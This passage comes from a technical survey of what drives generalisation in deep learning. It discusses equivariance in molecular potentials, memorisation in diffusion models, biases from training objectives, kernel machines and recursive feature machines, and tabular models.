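Similarly, *Position: The Inevitable Transition to Machine Learning in Quantum Chemistry* (2026) reports that the error of NequIP, an equivariant network from 2022, fell faster with more data once its layers carried directions as well as plain numbers. The version with only plain numbers was already unaffected by rotation, but its scaling exponent was no better than that of other methods. The exponent may therefore improve because the network can describe directions in space in more detail. Equivariant layers are one way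 to carry that detail through the network while keeping track of orientation.

The paper also treats NequIP's most famous result with caution. On water and ice, NequIP trained on 133 configurations and matched the force accuracy of an earlier model trained on 133,500. That is the best case from a single system, and the two models differ in more than equivariance.

### Unconstrained networks that keep up

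The fitted laws from the molecular study imply that eSEN's error would be about an eighth of the unconstrained network's at 10<sup>18</sup> operations and about a fiftieth at 10<sup>21</sup>. But other researchers have since trained unconstrained networks that do about as well as eSEN.

Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*, gave an ordinary transformer only the atoms' types and coordinates and the molecule's charge and spin. The transformer, with a billion weights, came close to the accuracy of a six-million-weight eSEN when both were trained on the same four million molecules with the same number of operations. It was also faster in wall-clock time, because processors and software suit transformers well.

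The transformer had learned much of the geometry from data. When the researchers rotated a molecule, the predicted forces rotated almost exactly with it, with an average similarity above 0.99, where 1 is perfect. In early layers, attention between two atoms fell roughly with the square of their distance and faded at about 6 to 12 ångströms, the range at which designers of molecular networks usually cut off interactions by hand.

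Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, got further with PET, a network that has no built-in rotational symmetry but treats atoms as an unordered set and looks only at nearby ones. On a standard test of finding stable materials, PET practically tied with eSEN, scoring 0.924 to eSEN's 0.925. On a molecular dataset called SPICE, PET had lower energy errors than eSEN in all seven categories and lower force errors in five. PET needed three times as many passes through the data, but each pass took less compute, and the researchers estimate that the two networks used about the same amount in total.

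These results suggest that the exponent of 0.142 is specific to one unconstrained network. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh chose message passing because ordinary transformers were unstable in their tests. Kreiman's group successfully trained an ordinary transformer by having it first predict rounded values one at a time, as a language model predicts words, and then predict exact energies and forces.

But a tie at one compute budget doesn't show how quickly each model improves as compute grows. Under the scaling law for eSEN, its weights should grow in step with its data, so a version with only six million weights may perform worse than the best eSEN for the same compute. Kreiman and colleagues found that their transformer's error followed a power law in its size, but they didn't fit a corresponding law for eSEN.

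### AlphaFold 3

The best-known system to drop equivariance is AlphaFold 3, from Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, which predicts the structure of proteins together with DNA, drugs and other molecules. AlphaFold 2 placed atoms with an equivariant module. In *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) replaced it with a diffusion module, which starts from random coordinates and removes the noise step by step. The new module has no built-in rotational symmetry and instead trains on randomly rotated and shifted structures.

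The team replaced the equivariant module mainly for simplicity. AlphaFold 2 described each amino acid by its own frame of reference and a set of angles, which becomes complicated for arbitrary molecules. The team had also noticed that removing most of the old module's complexity reduced accuracy only modestly. AlphaFold 3 was much more accurate than earlier tools on several kinds of problem, but it differed from its predecessor in many ways, so it isn't known how an equivariant version would have performed.

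Abundant data does not explain this choice. Abramson and colleagues report that some of the model's abilities declined during training, most likely because it overfitted to a limited number of examples. Random rotations take almost no compute to generate, so a team can use them to teach this symmetry even when structures are scarce. The rest of AlphaFold 3 is far from a general-purpose network, because a large component maintains a description of every pair of units in the complex.

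### What could reconcile the findings

Some symmetries are much harder to learn from examples than others. Bigi and colleagues estimate how many transformed copies of a structure would cover each symmetry at a resolution of 0.1 ångströms:

| Symmetry | Copies needed |
|---|---|
| Inversion through a point | 2 |
| Rotation, for atoms up to 4 ångströms away | about 20,000 |
| Shifts of a repeating cell 10 ångströms wide | about 1,000,000 |
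| Reordering 30 neighbouring atoms | 30!, or about 3 × 10<sup>32</sup> |

This matches what designers do. Almost every modern potential, including those called unconstrained, has reordering and shifts built in, and the dispute is about rotation. The estimates are probably too high, though, because they assume that a network learns nothing about one arrangement from another. Kreiman and colleagues numbered the atoms, which gave their transformer a false order to ignore. Shuffling the numbers changed its energy predictions by less than 5% of its usual error, even though it cannot have been trained on more than a tiny fraction of the possible orders.

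Whether the symmetry is exact also matters. In Welling's trade-off, an assumption leaves a lasting error only if it is partly wrong. That could explain why the advantage of convolution fades with hundreds of millions of photographs, but it gives no reason to expect the advantage of building in rotational symmetry to fade in physics, where the symmetry is exact. If an equivariant network falls behind there, it must be for another reason, such as slow layers or restrictions on its operations that limit what it can express.

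Users differ in how exactly they need a model to respect symmetry. *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2026) scored published models on whether their predictions respect rotation. Models with built-in symmetry mostly scored 1.000, while PET and other unconstrained models scored close to zero. This difference hardly matters for average accuracy, since *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries* (2026) cites studies in which the symmetry errors were negligible compared with the models' ordinary errors.

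Built-in structure can matter in particular calculations. One crystal form of titanium is unstable, but its symmetry makes the forces on the atoms cancel exactly, so the atoms stay in place in an equivariant model. In PET, which is not equivariant by design, tiny asymmetries in the predicted forces pushed the atoms into a different crystal structure. Bigi and colleagues suggest that escaping an unstable structure may even be useful, and a user who wants to keep the original symmetry can subtract the forces that violate it.

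More data doesn't reliably produce exact symmetry either. The certification study includes models with rotation symmetry built in but not reflection symmetry. Some of these models learned reflection symmetry to the limits of numerical precision while others built the same way did not, and the size of the training set did not predict which ones would.

At any given budget, a network that takes ten times as long per operation loses a tenfold advantage in operations, which is most of what equivariance gained in the rigid-body experiment. But a fixed slowdown can't offset a better scaling exponent indefinitely. Using the exponents for molecular forces, a tenfold handicap in compute raises eSEN's error by a factor of about 2.5, and eSEN would make up that loss relative to the unconstrained network once compute had grown about 35 times.

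Differences in scale are the hardest to allow for. The rigid-body runs stopped at 10<sup>19</sup> operations, a millionth of what the largest language models of the time used, and Ngo and Ravanbakhsh limited every network to a size that fits on one graphics processor. PET has up to 730 million weights, but its developers compared finished models without fitting exponents. Measuring the exponents would require training a good unconstrained transformer and a good equivariant network at many compute budgets, using the best model size for each. Until someone does this, the evidence that equivariance improves the exponent is limited to small networks, and the case that large networks can do without it rests on single points on their scaling curves.

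## What the training objective contributes to generalisation

Most of the comparisons so far changed the architecture or the optimiser and kept the training objective fixed. The objective defines which networks count as best, and it also affects which of the many good networks training finds. For example, a perfect model of English would be optimal both for predicting the next word and for filling in words hidden throughout a passage. But real networks are imperfect, and a network trained on one of these tasks can make different mistakes from a network trained on the other.

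If defining the goal were enough, a network that minimised its training objective exactly would generalise. Image generators are a counterexample.

### Why a perfect diffusion model could only copy

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise. During training, a program adds random noise to a training image, and the network estimates the original. The objective is the average squared error of these estimates over all the images and many noise levels. To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise and moves it towards the network's estimate in steps, lowering the noise level as it goes.

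Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, explain why a network that minimised this objective exactly could never produce a new image:

1. Any of the training images could have produced a given noisy image *x*. For squared error, the best estimate of the original is the average of all the training images *x<sub>i</sub>*, each weighted by the probability that it was the source.
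2. If the noise has variance σ², and leaving out a step that rescales the images, this estimate is

$$\hat x=\sum_i W_i\,x_i,\qquad W_i=\frac{e^{-\|x-x_i\|^2/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_j e^{-\|x-x_j\|^2/2\sigma^2}}.$$

3. The closer *x* is to one training image, the larger that image's weight, and the more strongly the next step pulls *x* towards it.
4. As the noise level falls, one weight approaches 1 and *x* ends up at that training image.

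Suppose there are two training images of one pixel each, one black (−1) and one white (1), and *x* is 0.2. When σ is 1, the white image has a weight of 60% and the best estimate is about 0.2. When σ is 0.3, the white image has a weight of almost 99% and the best estimate is 0.98.

The argument depends on the training set being finite. With unlimited images, the same objective would lead to the true distribution of images. On a finite set, any new image is an error by the standard of the training loss. Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, contrast a diffusion model, which has failed if it fits its training set perfectly, with a classification network, which can fit every training example and still do well on new ones.

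A diffusion model that exactly minimised its training objective would only reproduce its training images. Diffusion models generate new images, so training must miss the exact minimum. Random errors would only produce noise or blur, so we also need to explain why training misses the minimum in a way that produces new images.

### New images from locality and equivariance

Kamb and Ganguli looked for the explanation in convolution. They derived the function that minimises the denoising loss under the two restrictions of a convolutional network, locality and equivariance to shifts.

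| Restriction | What the best permitted function generates |
|---|---|
| None | Copies of training images |
| Equivariance to shifts | Shifted copies of training images |
| Locality | Mosaics of patches from different training images, each patch in its original position |
| Both | Mosaics of patches from any training image and any position |

With locality, each pixel has its own weights, based only on a small window of pixels around it, so distant parts of the picture can move towards different training images.

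If the training set has one all-black and one all-white image, the unrestricted function generates only these two images. With a 3 × 3 pixel window, the local function can generate any black-and-white pattern in which every pixel has the majority colour of the 3 × 3 patch around it. Vertical stripes at least two pixels wide satisfy this rule, and a 32 × 32 image that wraps around at its edges allows about 4.9 million different striped patterns of this kind.

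To test the theory, Kamb and Ganguli compared images from their formula with images from trained convolutional networks given the same starting noise. The median *r*², which is 1 for a perfect match, was between 0.89 and 0.96 across two network designs and four collections of small images. For one design trained on faces, the version of the formula without equivariance fitted better, possibly because eyes and mouths are in similar places in every picture. The formula also reproduced familiar flaws, such as trousers with three legs, because the windows are less than about five pixels wide late in the process and distant parts of a garment form independently.

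The match is partly fitted, because the researchers set the window size for each stage to suit the trained networks. It is also weaker for networks with attention layers, which are not local. For one such network trained on CIFAR-10, the median *r*² was 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the theory of pure copying. Attention often seemed to turn the mosaic into a recognisable object, which the theory doesn't explain.

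### Stopping before the copying starts

Flexible networks do learn to copy if training continues long enough. Marion and Wu trained U-Nets, convolutional networks that can combine information from the whole image, on 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 images. The networks, which had 3 million to 201 million weights, generated new images at first and near-copies of training images later.

The number of training steps before copying began grew in proportion to the number of images. At that rate, a model would take about a million times as many steps to start copying two billion images as to start copying 2,048. Marion and Wu therefore consider it largely settled that big diffusion models rarely copy because developers stop training long before that point.

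To generalise, a model must produce images that resemble real ones as well as avoid copying its training data, since a model that output pure noise would never copy anything. More training data delayed copying and improved the images. Larger networks started copying sooner, but their best images before that point were also better, so the ratio of network size to data can't explain both effects. Smaller batches and larger steps also improved the best images. This suggests that the optimiser has a bias that acts during training, whereas most theory describes where training ends up.

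Copying is also hard to detect with the usual measures of image quality. The distance between generated and real images was almost the same whether the real images were training or test photographs, even after a model had begun to copy. Copying was detectable from the denoising loss on test images, but that loss is a poor measure of how good the images look.

Locality and weight sharing predict which new images a simple convolutional network makes, and the length of training explains why more flexible networks don't copy their training images. Marion and Wu used only U-Nets, so their experiments don't show how much the architecture contributes to image quality before copying begins.

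### Language models with equal loss

Even with unlimited text, a language model's training objective can fail to determine the resulting model. Developers usually judge pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text, by its loss on new text. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) tested whether models with the same loss are equally useful for other tasks in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*.

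The researchers generated artificial text from known sources, including a random grammar, so that they could calculate the lowest possible loss and never run out of data. They trained models to fill in hidden words until the loss was close to this minimum. They then fixed each model's weights and trained a linear classifier on its internal representation, for example to identify a grammatical category in the sentence. The table shows the results for text from the grammar.

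| Model | Pre-training loss | Accuracy, task A | Accuracy, task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Deliberately harmful training | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The harmful training added an objective designed to make the representation less useful without raising the loss. The lookup table is a hypothetical model whose representation is the correct probability of each word. It has the best possible loss but the least useful representation, so predicting words perfectly does not make a representation useful.

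Among models with almost the same loss, the larger ones were 6.9, 4.5 and 2.0 percentage points more accurate on the new tasks for the three kinds of text. Accuracy also kept rising during training after the loss had stopped falling. That rise is the best evidence in the study of an optimiser bias, because neither the architecture nor the objective changed.

Liu and colleagues attribute this to the noise in small batches. Even a perfect model can't predict a hidden word with certainty, so each batch still pushes the weights in a slightly different direction. They proved, under some assumptions about the loss, that these pushes gradually move the weights towards flatter minima. In their experiments, models at flatter minima also had more useful representations. The minimum reached by the harmful training, for instance, was more than twice as sharp as the one reached by ordinary training.

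Getting this close to the minimum loss is hard with real text, so the results may not carry over to large language models. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that pre-training loss usually correlates well with usefulness.

### The preference for probable text

Today's large language models mostly start with next-token prediction. As a goal, it excludes no kind of text, because the probability of any passage is a product of next-token probabilities:

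$$P(r_1,\dots,r_L)=\prod_{i=1}^{L}P(r_i\mid r_1,\dots,r_{i-1})$$

A perfect next-token predictor would be a perfect model of text, including text that takes planning to write, but predictors that fall short of this tend to favour common word sequences, even in tasks with a single correct answer.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, derive this bias from Bayes' rule:

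$$P(\text{output}\mid\text{input})\propto P(\text{input}\mid\text{output})\,P(\text{output})$$

One of their tasks was to decode messages in which every letter had moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet. In principle, the first factor settles the answer, since it is zero for every wrong output. But a network's estimate of it is never exact. Suppose that the letters favour "chanted" over "changed" by 20 to 1, but that "changed" is 100 times as likely in the sentence "their names were ... for security reasons". Together, the two factors favour "changed" by 5 to 1. (The numbers are invented, but GPT-4 made this mistake.)

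When GPT-4 reversed lists of words, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was a probable sentence and 53% if it was an improbable one. The procedure for decoding a shift cipher is the same for every shift, but GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages with shifts of 1, 3 or 13 places, the three most common online, and under 3% of those with any other shift.

This preference helps whenever the right answer is ordinary text. But it may owe little to next-token prediction in particular. McCoy and colleagues expect any system that models the distribution of text to favour probable outputs, and any statistical learner to do better on common tasks. Later training with a different objective did not remove the bias. McCoy and colleagues found in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) that OpenAI's o1, which was also trained by reinforcement learning on reasoning problems,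 decoded 92% of the most probable messages but only 47% of the least probable.

### A task that next-token training makes harder

*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) identifies a weakness that comes from training on one token at a time. In its puzzle, several chains of numbered points lead away from a start, and the model has to write out the chain that ends at a given goal. If the chains are 4–7–2–8 and 4–9–5–6 and the goal is 6, the answer is 4, 9, 5, 6. Only the first step, from 4 to 9, involves a choice, and an easy way to make it is to work backwards from the goal.

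In ordinary next-token training, the model receives the correct earlier tokens when it predicts each later one. Given the 9, it can find the 5 by looking up the link that starts at 9, and then find the 6 in the same way. Once it has learned to do this, predicting the later points doesn't train it to search backward. Only predicting the first step does, and the model gets that step right reliably only if every stage of the search is correct. With ten candidate operations at each of five stages, there are 100,000 combinations, and only one lowers the loss. Sutskever's networks had a similar difficulty with long parity problems, where partial solutions don't help.

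Researchers trained transformers and Mamba, a different architecture, on 200,000 puzzles until they made no errors. On new puzzles of the same shape, the models did no better than choosing a chain at random. When given a wrong first step, they nearly always followed that chain to its end, which confirms that they had learned the trick of following whichever chain they were started on.

Training the models to write the answer backwards made the puzzle easy. Hiding the earlier answer tokens during training, so that the models had to predict the whole chain from the puzzle alone, also worked for some of the easier puzzles, but *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) notes that it did not work consistently.

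A model that solved these puzzles would have a lower next-token loss than the ones that failed, and the successes with hidden tokens show that at least some of the networks could represent a solution. So next-token prediction defined the right goal but made it hard for gradient descent to reach. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that even infinite data would not help, because the trick works on every example. They suspect learning to plan a story has the same problem, but did not test this.

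### Diffusion and next-token models on scarce text

Some language models use a diffusion objective instead. A masked diffusion model hides a random share of the tokens in a passage and predicts them from the rest, so it trains on predicting tokens in many orders, not just left to right.

Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, trained 100 models of each kind on small amounts of text, which most of the models went through many times. With 100 million distinct tokens, the losses on new text were:

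| | Next-token | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Loss after one pass | 7.07 | 10.65 |
| Best loss | 3.71 | 3.55 |
| Passes at best loss | 50 | 500 |

The next-token models learned faster but eventually overfitted, while the diffusion models were still improving when the experiments ended. In a further test with 500 million tokens, the diffusion model did better on seven of nine language benchmarks.

Diffusion needs a lot of compute to gain this advantage. The compute it needed to catch up grew as the number of distinct tokens to the power 2.17, so ten times as much text requires about 150 times as much compute. Diffusion is therefore most useful when text is scarce and compute is plentiful.

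Prabhudesai and colleagues attribute the advantage to the variety of token orders, which works like data augmentation. When they trained next-token models on each text in 16 different orders, the models' loss approached that of diffusion models. Randomly hiding input tokens or dropping attention links while keeping the usual order did not help. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) instead attributes most of the advantage to randomly hiding tokens. It reports that next-token models with dropout and a weight penalty use scarce data at least as well as diffusion models do.

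It isn't clear which kind of randomness matters most. But in both studies, next-token models matched or nearly matched diffusion models after changes to their training, so the benefit does not depend on the diffusion objective itself.

### Learning features without labels

Contrastive learning trains a network on unlabelled images. A program makes altered copies of each image, for instance by cropping or recolouring it. The loss is low when copies of the same image have similar representations and copies of different images have dissimilar ones. A simple classifier then uses these representations to predict labels.

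Saunshi, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases*, proved that a low contrastive loss cannot by itself guarantee useful representations. In their main example, each input is a list of 1s and −1s, and the label depends only on the first few entries. Data augmentation shrinks all the other entries by a random factor. An ideal representation keeps the first few entries and discards the rest.

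Shrinking an entry doesn't change its sign, though, so a flexible network can recover the original list from any altered copy and give each list any representation. Shuffling the ideal representations among the lists would thoroughly mix the classes without changing the loss, because copies of the same list would still match and different lists would be as far apart overall as before.

| Representation | Contrastive loss | Accuracy |
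|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 4.939 | 100% |
| Shuffled | 4.939 | 50% |
| Two-layer network | 5.039 | 74.1% |
| Two-layer network with weight penalty | 5.040 | 89.5% |
| Linear model | 5.134 | 99.5% |

The linear model has the highest loss and almost perfect accuracy, because it is too restricted to use most of the misleading solutions.

The proof applies whenever different inputs never produce the same altered copy and the representation is small relative to the number of inputs. Photographs seem to come close to meeting the first condition. Given an altered copy of one of 5,000 CIFAR-10 images from the same class, a network could identify the original with more than 99.5% accuracy.

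*The Loss Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that when the data lack a certain kind of diversity, contrastive training fails to recover their underlying structure, however large the dataset, unless the network is suitably restricted. In *A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning*, HaoChen and Ma (2022) proved that a network with limited capacity recovers groupings that suit its architecture and ignores many others. Its features will be useful if the labels follow the groupings it recovers.

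### How far the causes can be separated

Researchers can change the objective, the architecture or the optimiser one at a time, but the effect of each depends on the others. With the usual alterations to CIFAR-10 images, Saunshi and colleagues found that three architectures behaved much alike: a convolutional network, a vision transformer and MLP-Mixer, which uses dense layers to combine image patches. They then added a few pseudorandom pixels that identified each image but carried no information about its class. The convolutional network ignored these pixels and still classified well. The other two reached a much lower loss than the convolutional network, but their accuracy fell to nearly chance. A single number therefore can't measure the importance of architecture, even for one dataset.

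The boundaries between the three causes are also partly a matter of definition. The weight penalty that raised the two-layer network's accuracy by 15 points can be implemented as a term in the objective or as a step in the optimiser. The alterations in contrastive learning are data augmentation, but they also define the objective, because they determine which inputs should have similar representations. Prabhudesai and colleagues tried to change only the objective, but their diffusion models also let each token draw on later ones, an architectural change.

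When two networks have the same loss but perform differently, the objective cannot fully explain their performance. But this doesn't let us measure how much each cause contributes. Kamb and Ganguli's mosaics minimise the denoising loss among functions that are local and equivariant. They depend on both the loss and these restrictions, because minimising the loss without the restrictions gives copies of the training images, and the restrictions alone don't determine which images are produced.

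## Whether other learning methods could have done as well

If deep learning was special, other methods should do clearly worse on the same data. Support vector machines lost the ImageNet contest in 2012, but they differed from AlexNet in several ways, so the result doesn't show which difference mattered. Researchers have since built a better test, using methods that keep most of a deep network's structure but leave out one ingredient.

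### Kernel machines and very wide networks

A kernel machine makes predictions by comparing a new input with every training example. The kernel *K*(*x*, *z*) is a formula that gives a large value when *x* and *z* are similar. The Laplace kernel, for instance, is 1 for identical inputs and falls to 0.37 when they are a set distance apart. The prediction is a weighted sum over the training examples:

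$$f(x)=\sum_i \alpha_i K(x,x_i)$$

Fitting the weights α<sub>i</sub> means solving a system of linear equations, one per training example. Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues explain in *xRFM* (2025) that this is equivalent to passing the input through a fixed feature map and fitting a linear model to the result. Support vector machines belong to this family of methods.

In 2018 Arthur Jacot and colleagues found that very wide neural networks also turn into kernel machines. When gradient descent corrects a network's output on an example *z*, its output on another input *x* changes too, by an amount proportional to

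$$K(x,z)=\sum_w \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial w}\,\frac{\partial f(z)}{\partial w},$$

where the sum covers all the weights *w*. In an ordinary network these derivatives change as training moves the weights. In a very wide one, so many weights share the work that each barely moves, and *K* stays as it was at the start. This fixed *K* is the neural tangent kernel. An infinitely wide network, with its starting weights scaled in the standard way for this theory, makes the same predictions after training as a kernel machine that uses it.

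The infinite network has layers, convolution and gradient descent, but its features never change. Comparing it with a network of ordinary width therefore gives a fairly clean measure of what feature learning contributes. Feature learning doesn't depend only on width, though. Simon and colleagues note that shrinking a network's outputs at the start of training also encourages it.

### Kernels against trained networks on images

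Arora, Du and colleagues (2019) worked out how to calculate this kernel exactly for convolutional networks in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*. They compared the kernels with trained networks on CIFAR-10, without data augmentation or other aids. Pooling here means averaging each of the network's final maps over the whole image. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| Layers | Kernel, no pooling | Network, no pooling | Kernel, pooling | Network, pooling |
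|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 64.47 | 59.97 | 70.47 | 63.81 |
| 4 | 65.52 | 60.20 | 75.93 | 80.93 |
| 6 | 66.03 | 64.11 | 76.73 | 83.75 |
| 11 | 65.90 | 69.48 | 77.43 | 82.92 |
| 21 | 64.09 | 75.57 | 77.08 | 83.30 |

The best network was about six percentage points more accurate than the best kernel, but at three layers the kernels were more accurate. Without pooling, going from 3 to 21 layers raised the network's accuracy by almost 16 points but did not improve the kernel's. Much of the benefit of depth in these networks seems to require features that change during training.

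Kernels improved a good deal after 2019. *Enhanced Convolutional Neural Tangent Kernels* (2019) reached 89% with extra averaging and mirrored images, which matched AlexNet. Adlam, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples*, enlarged the CIFAR-10 training set 20-fold with altered copies and reached 91.2%. They list these accuracies for kernels and for trained networks of the same type, all with augmentation:

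| Architecture | Kernel | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 64.1% | 69.4% |
| Convolutional, no pooling | 81.3% | 85.6% |
| Convolutional, pooling | 91.2% | 96.0% |

Moving from the first architecture to the last raises the accuracy of both kernels and networks by about 27 points, while training the features adds four or five. So on this dataset, architecture matters far more than feature learning. The small gap between the best kernel and the best network is still important, because the kernel makes more than twice as many mistakes.

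On some other data, the kernels did as well as networks or better. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 images in 200 classes, a kernel scored 44.7% without augmentation, compared with published scores of 43.1% for a ResNet-18 and 45.4% for a newer design. Adlam and colleagues also beat the best reported results on three of six tests of predicting how mutations affect a viral protein.

One measurement suggests that the gap between networks and kernels on images grows with more data. In *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022) trained a convolutional network and its kernel to tell dogs from horses in artificial CIFAR-like images. The scaling exponent for data was 0.307 for the network and 0.213 for the kernel. At those rates, halving the error takes about 10 times as much data for the network and 26 times as much for the kernel.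 They also found that a network eventually got worse as it was made extremely wide, with its error approaching the kernel's. They compared each network only with its own kernel, so a different kernel might scale better.

The computation and storage that kernels need would have limited their use even if they had been as accurate as deep networks. A kernel machine of this kind compares every pair of training examples. Calculating one of the better kernels for CIFAR-10 takes about 300 hours on a graphics processor, and the kernel for five million images filled 100 terabytes. At the image size usual for ImageNet, each comparison would take about 2,400 times as much computation as on CIFAR-10.

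### A target that depends on 3 of 100 inputs

A small example shows why fixed features can be such a handicap. Suppose that each input is a list of 100 numbers, each 1 or −1, and the target is

$$y=x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3.$$

The other 97 numbers are irrelevant, but the learner isn't given that information. If it were, it would have only eight cases to learn, and 40 random examples would include all eight about 96% of the time.

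Many standard kernels measure the similarity of two lists by their overlap, which is the number of positions where they agree minus the number where they differ. Agreeing on all three relevant numbers adds 3 to the overlap, and differing on all three subtracts 3. The 97 irrelevant numbers add a random amount, typically about 10 in either direction, so the similarity is mostly noise.

There are also 161,700 ways to multiply three of the 100 numbers together, and a kernel that treats all inputs alike doesn't favor *x*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>3</sub> over the others. *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* (2019) proves that if *d* inputs are spread evenly in all directions and there are between *d*² and *d*³ examples, such a kernel misses every part of the target more complicated than a product of two inputs. For *d* = 100, that range is 10,000 to a million examples,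 though the theorem is exact only for very large *d*.

A network can change its first layer. The target is correlated with *x*<sub>1</sub>, so gradient descent strengthens the connections from *x*<sub>1</sub>. Once some units respond to *x*<sub>1</sub>, changes in *x*<sub>2</sub> have a consistent effect on the remaining error, and then changes in *x*<sub>3</sub> do too. *The merged-staircase property* (2022) gives a nearly exact condition for when two-layer networks can learn such a target from a number of examples proportional to *d*. This target meets the condition, but the product *x*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>3</sub> alone does not, because it is a parity problem like the ones Sutskever's networks failed to learn.

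The handicap shrinks when the irrelevant inputs hardly vary. If the 97 other numbers were always close to zero, they would add little noise to the overlap. *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?* (2020) shows that kernels become more competitive in such cases. It uses images as an example, because most of their variation lies in smooth patterns. That may be why kernels trail by only a few points on CIFAR-10.

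### Learning features without backpropagation

The example suggests giving a kernel machine a way to find out which inputs matter. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, did this with an algorithm they call a recursive feature machine. *Science* published a later version in 2024. The algorithm works as follows:

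1. Fit an ordinary kernel machine *f*.
2. At each training example, calculate the gradient ∇*f*, a list of how fast the prediction changes as each input changes.
3. Average the products of these gradients over the *n* examples:

$$M=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla f(x_i)\,\nabla f(x_i)^{\top}$$

4. Measure distance with *M*, so that differences in influential inputs count for more, and fit the kernel machine again.
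5. Repeat, usually no more than ten times.

In the 3-of-100 case, a successful run would produce large entries on the diagonal of *M* for the three relevant inputs and entries near zero for the other 97. The gradients are taken with respect to the inputs. The machine has no layers, so training does not involve sending errors back through layers of weights.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues believe that networks learn features in nearly the same way. In fully connected networks, a matrix computed from a layer's trained weights closely matched *M* for that layer. On 12 tasks with photographs of faces, the recursive feature machines picked out nearly the same pixels as the first layer of a network. Both methods also relied on the same shortcuts. In one test, a small star in the corner of 553 photographs indicated whether each showed a plane or a truck. The first kernel machine fitted all the training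 images but scored only 55.8% on new ones. Reweighting the pixels concentrated the weight on the star and raised the score to 100%.

The explanation has weak points. In *FACT*, Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues call the formula an educated guess without a theoretical basis, although one of them, Mikhail Belkin, helped propose it. But the algorithm's performance doesn't depend on whether the explanation is right.

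On 121 classification datasets in table form, the average accuracies were:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Recursive feature machine | 85.37% |
| Laplace kernel, fixed features | 83.76% |
| Neural tangent kernel | 82.70% |
| Random forest (many decision trees) | 81.96% |
| Fully connected network | 79.37% |

The fixed Laplace kernel was already 4.4 points ahead of the network, so feature learning accounts for only 1.6 of the six points between the first and last rows. Feature learning helped more on the larger datasets. The recursive feature machines took 40 minutes for all 121 datasets, and the networks took five hours.

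Deep learning combines feature learning with backpropagation through many layers. A learner can acquire useful features without backpropagation or many layers, at least when the features amount to a reweighting of the inputs. The principle is partly old, because the linear version of the recursive feature machine generalises a well-known statistical method for finding the few inputs that matter, as Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Drusvyatskiy (2024) showed in *Linear Recursive Feature Machines provably recover low-rank matrices*.

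The theorems on depth are about building features out of other features, which reweighting can't do. The basic machine learns only what a network's first layer learns. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) found it competitive with LeNet on image collections much simpler than ImageNet. *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (2026) argues that even a deep version would need very many examples when the target is built up in stages. It proposes another rule that trains a network one layer at a time, also without backpropagation. So building features out of other features may require depth but not backpropagation, though all of these experiments were far smaller in scale than a modern image or language model.

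### Tables, where trees kept their lead

For years, the main exception to deep learning's success was tabular data, which is data arranged in rows and columns, such as medical records or loan applications. Boosted decision trees usually performed best on it. They add up the predictions of many small trees, each made of yes/no questions about single columns.

In 2022 Léo Grinsztajn and colleagues asked why tree-based models still outperformed neural networks on tabular data. One of their explanations, which Beaglehole and colleagues take up, is that each column of a table tends to mean something by itself. Suppose that people default on loans when their income is below one threshold and their debt is above another. A decision tree can identify them with two tests, one on each column. Replacing the columns with their sum and difference would lose no information, but the tree would need many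 more tests. A dense network trained by plain gradient descent does equally well either way, as Li and colleagues' rotation argument implies, so it can't benefit from columns that are already meaningful. ReLU networks also have trouble with abrupt jumps in the answer, as Teney and colleagues found.

*xRFM*, the 2025 successor to the recursive feature machine, makes use of meaningful columns. Its kernels can treat each column separately, and it can reweight single columns without mixing them. It also divides large tables into parts of up to 60,000 rows and learns different features for each part. When it predicted taxi tips, for example, the pick-up location mattered much more in one part of the data than in another. Beaglehole and colleagues compared it with 31 other methods, including boosted trees and several neural networks. It had the best overall results on 100 datasets with numerical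 targets and came third on 200 classification datasets.

Deep learning has since caught up by another route. TabPFN is a transformer trained on many artificial tables, each generated by its own random rules. Given the labelled rows of a real table and some new rows, it predicts the missing labels without changing any weights. Its bias comes largely from the artificial tables, so developers can adjust that bias by changing the rules. The first version handled up to 1,000 rows. According to the developers' report, *TabPFN-3* (2026), the second version was the first model of this kind to beat well-tuned boosted trees on standard benchmarks, and such models have now replaced trees as the best predictors on small and medium-sized benchmarks.

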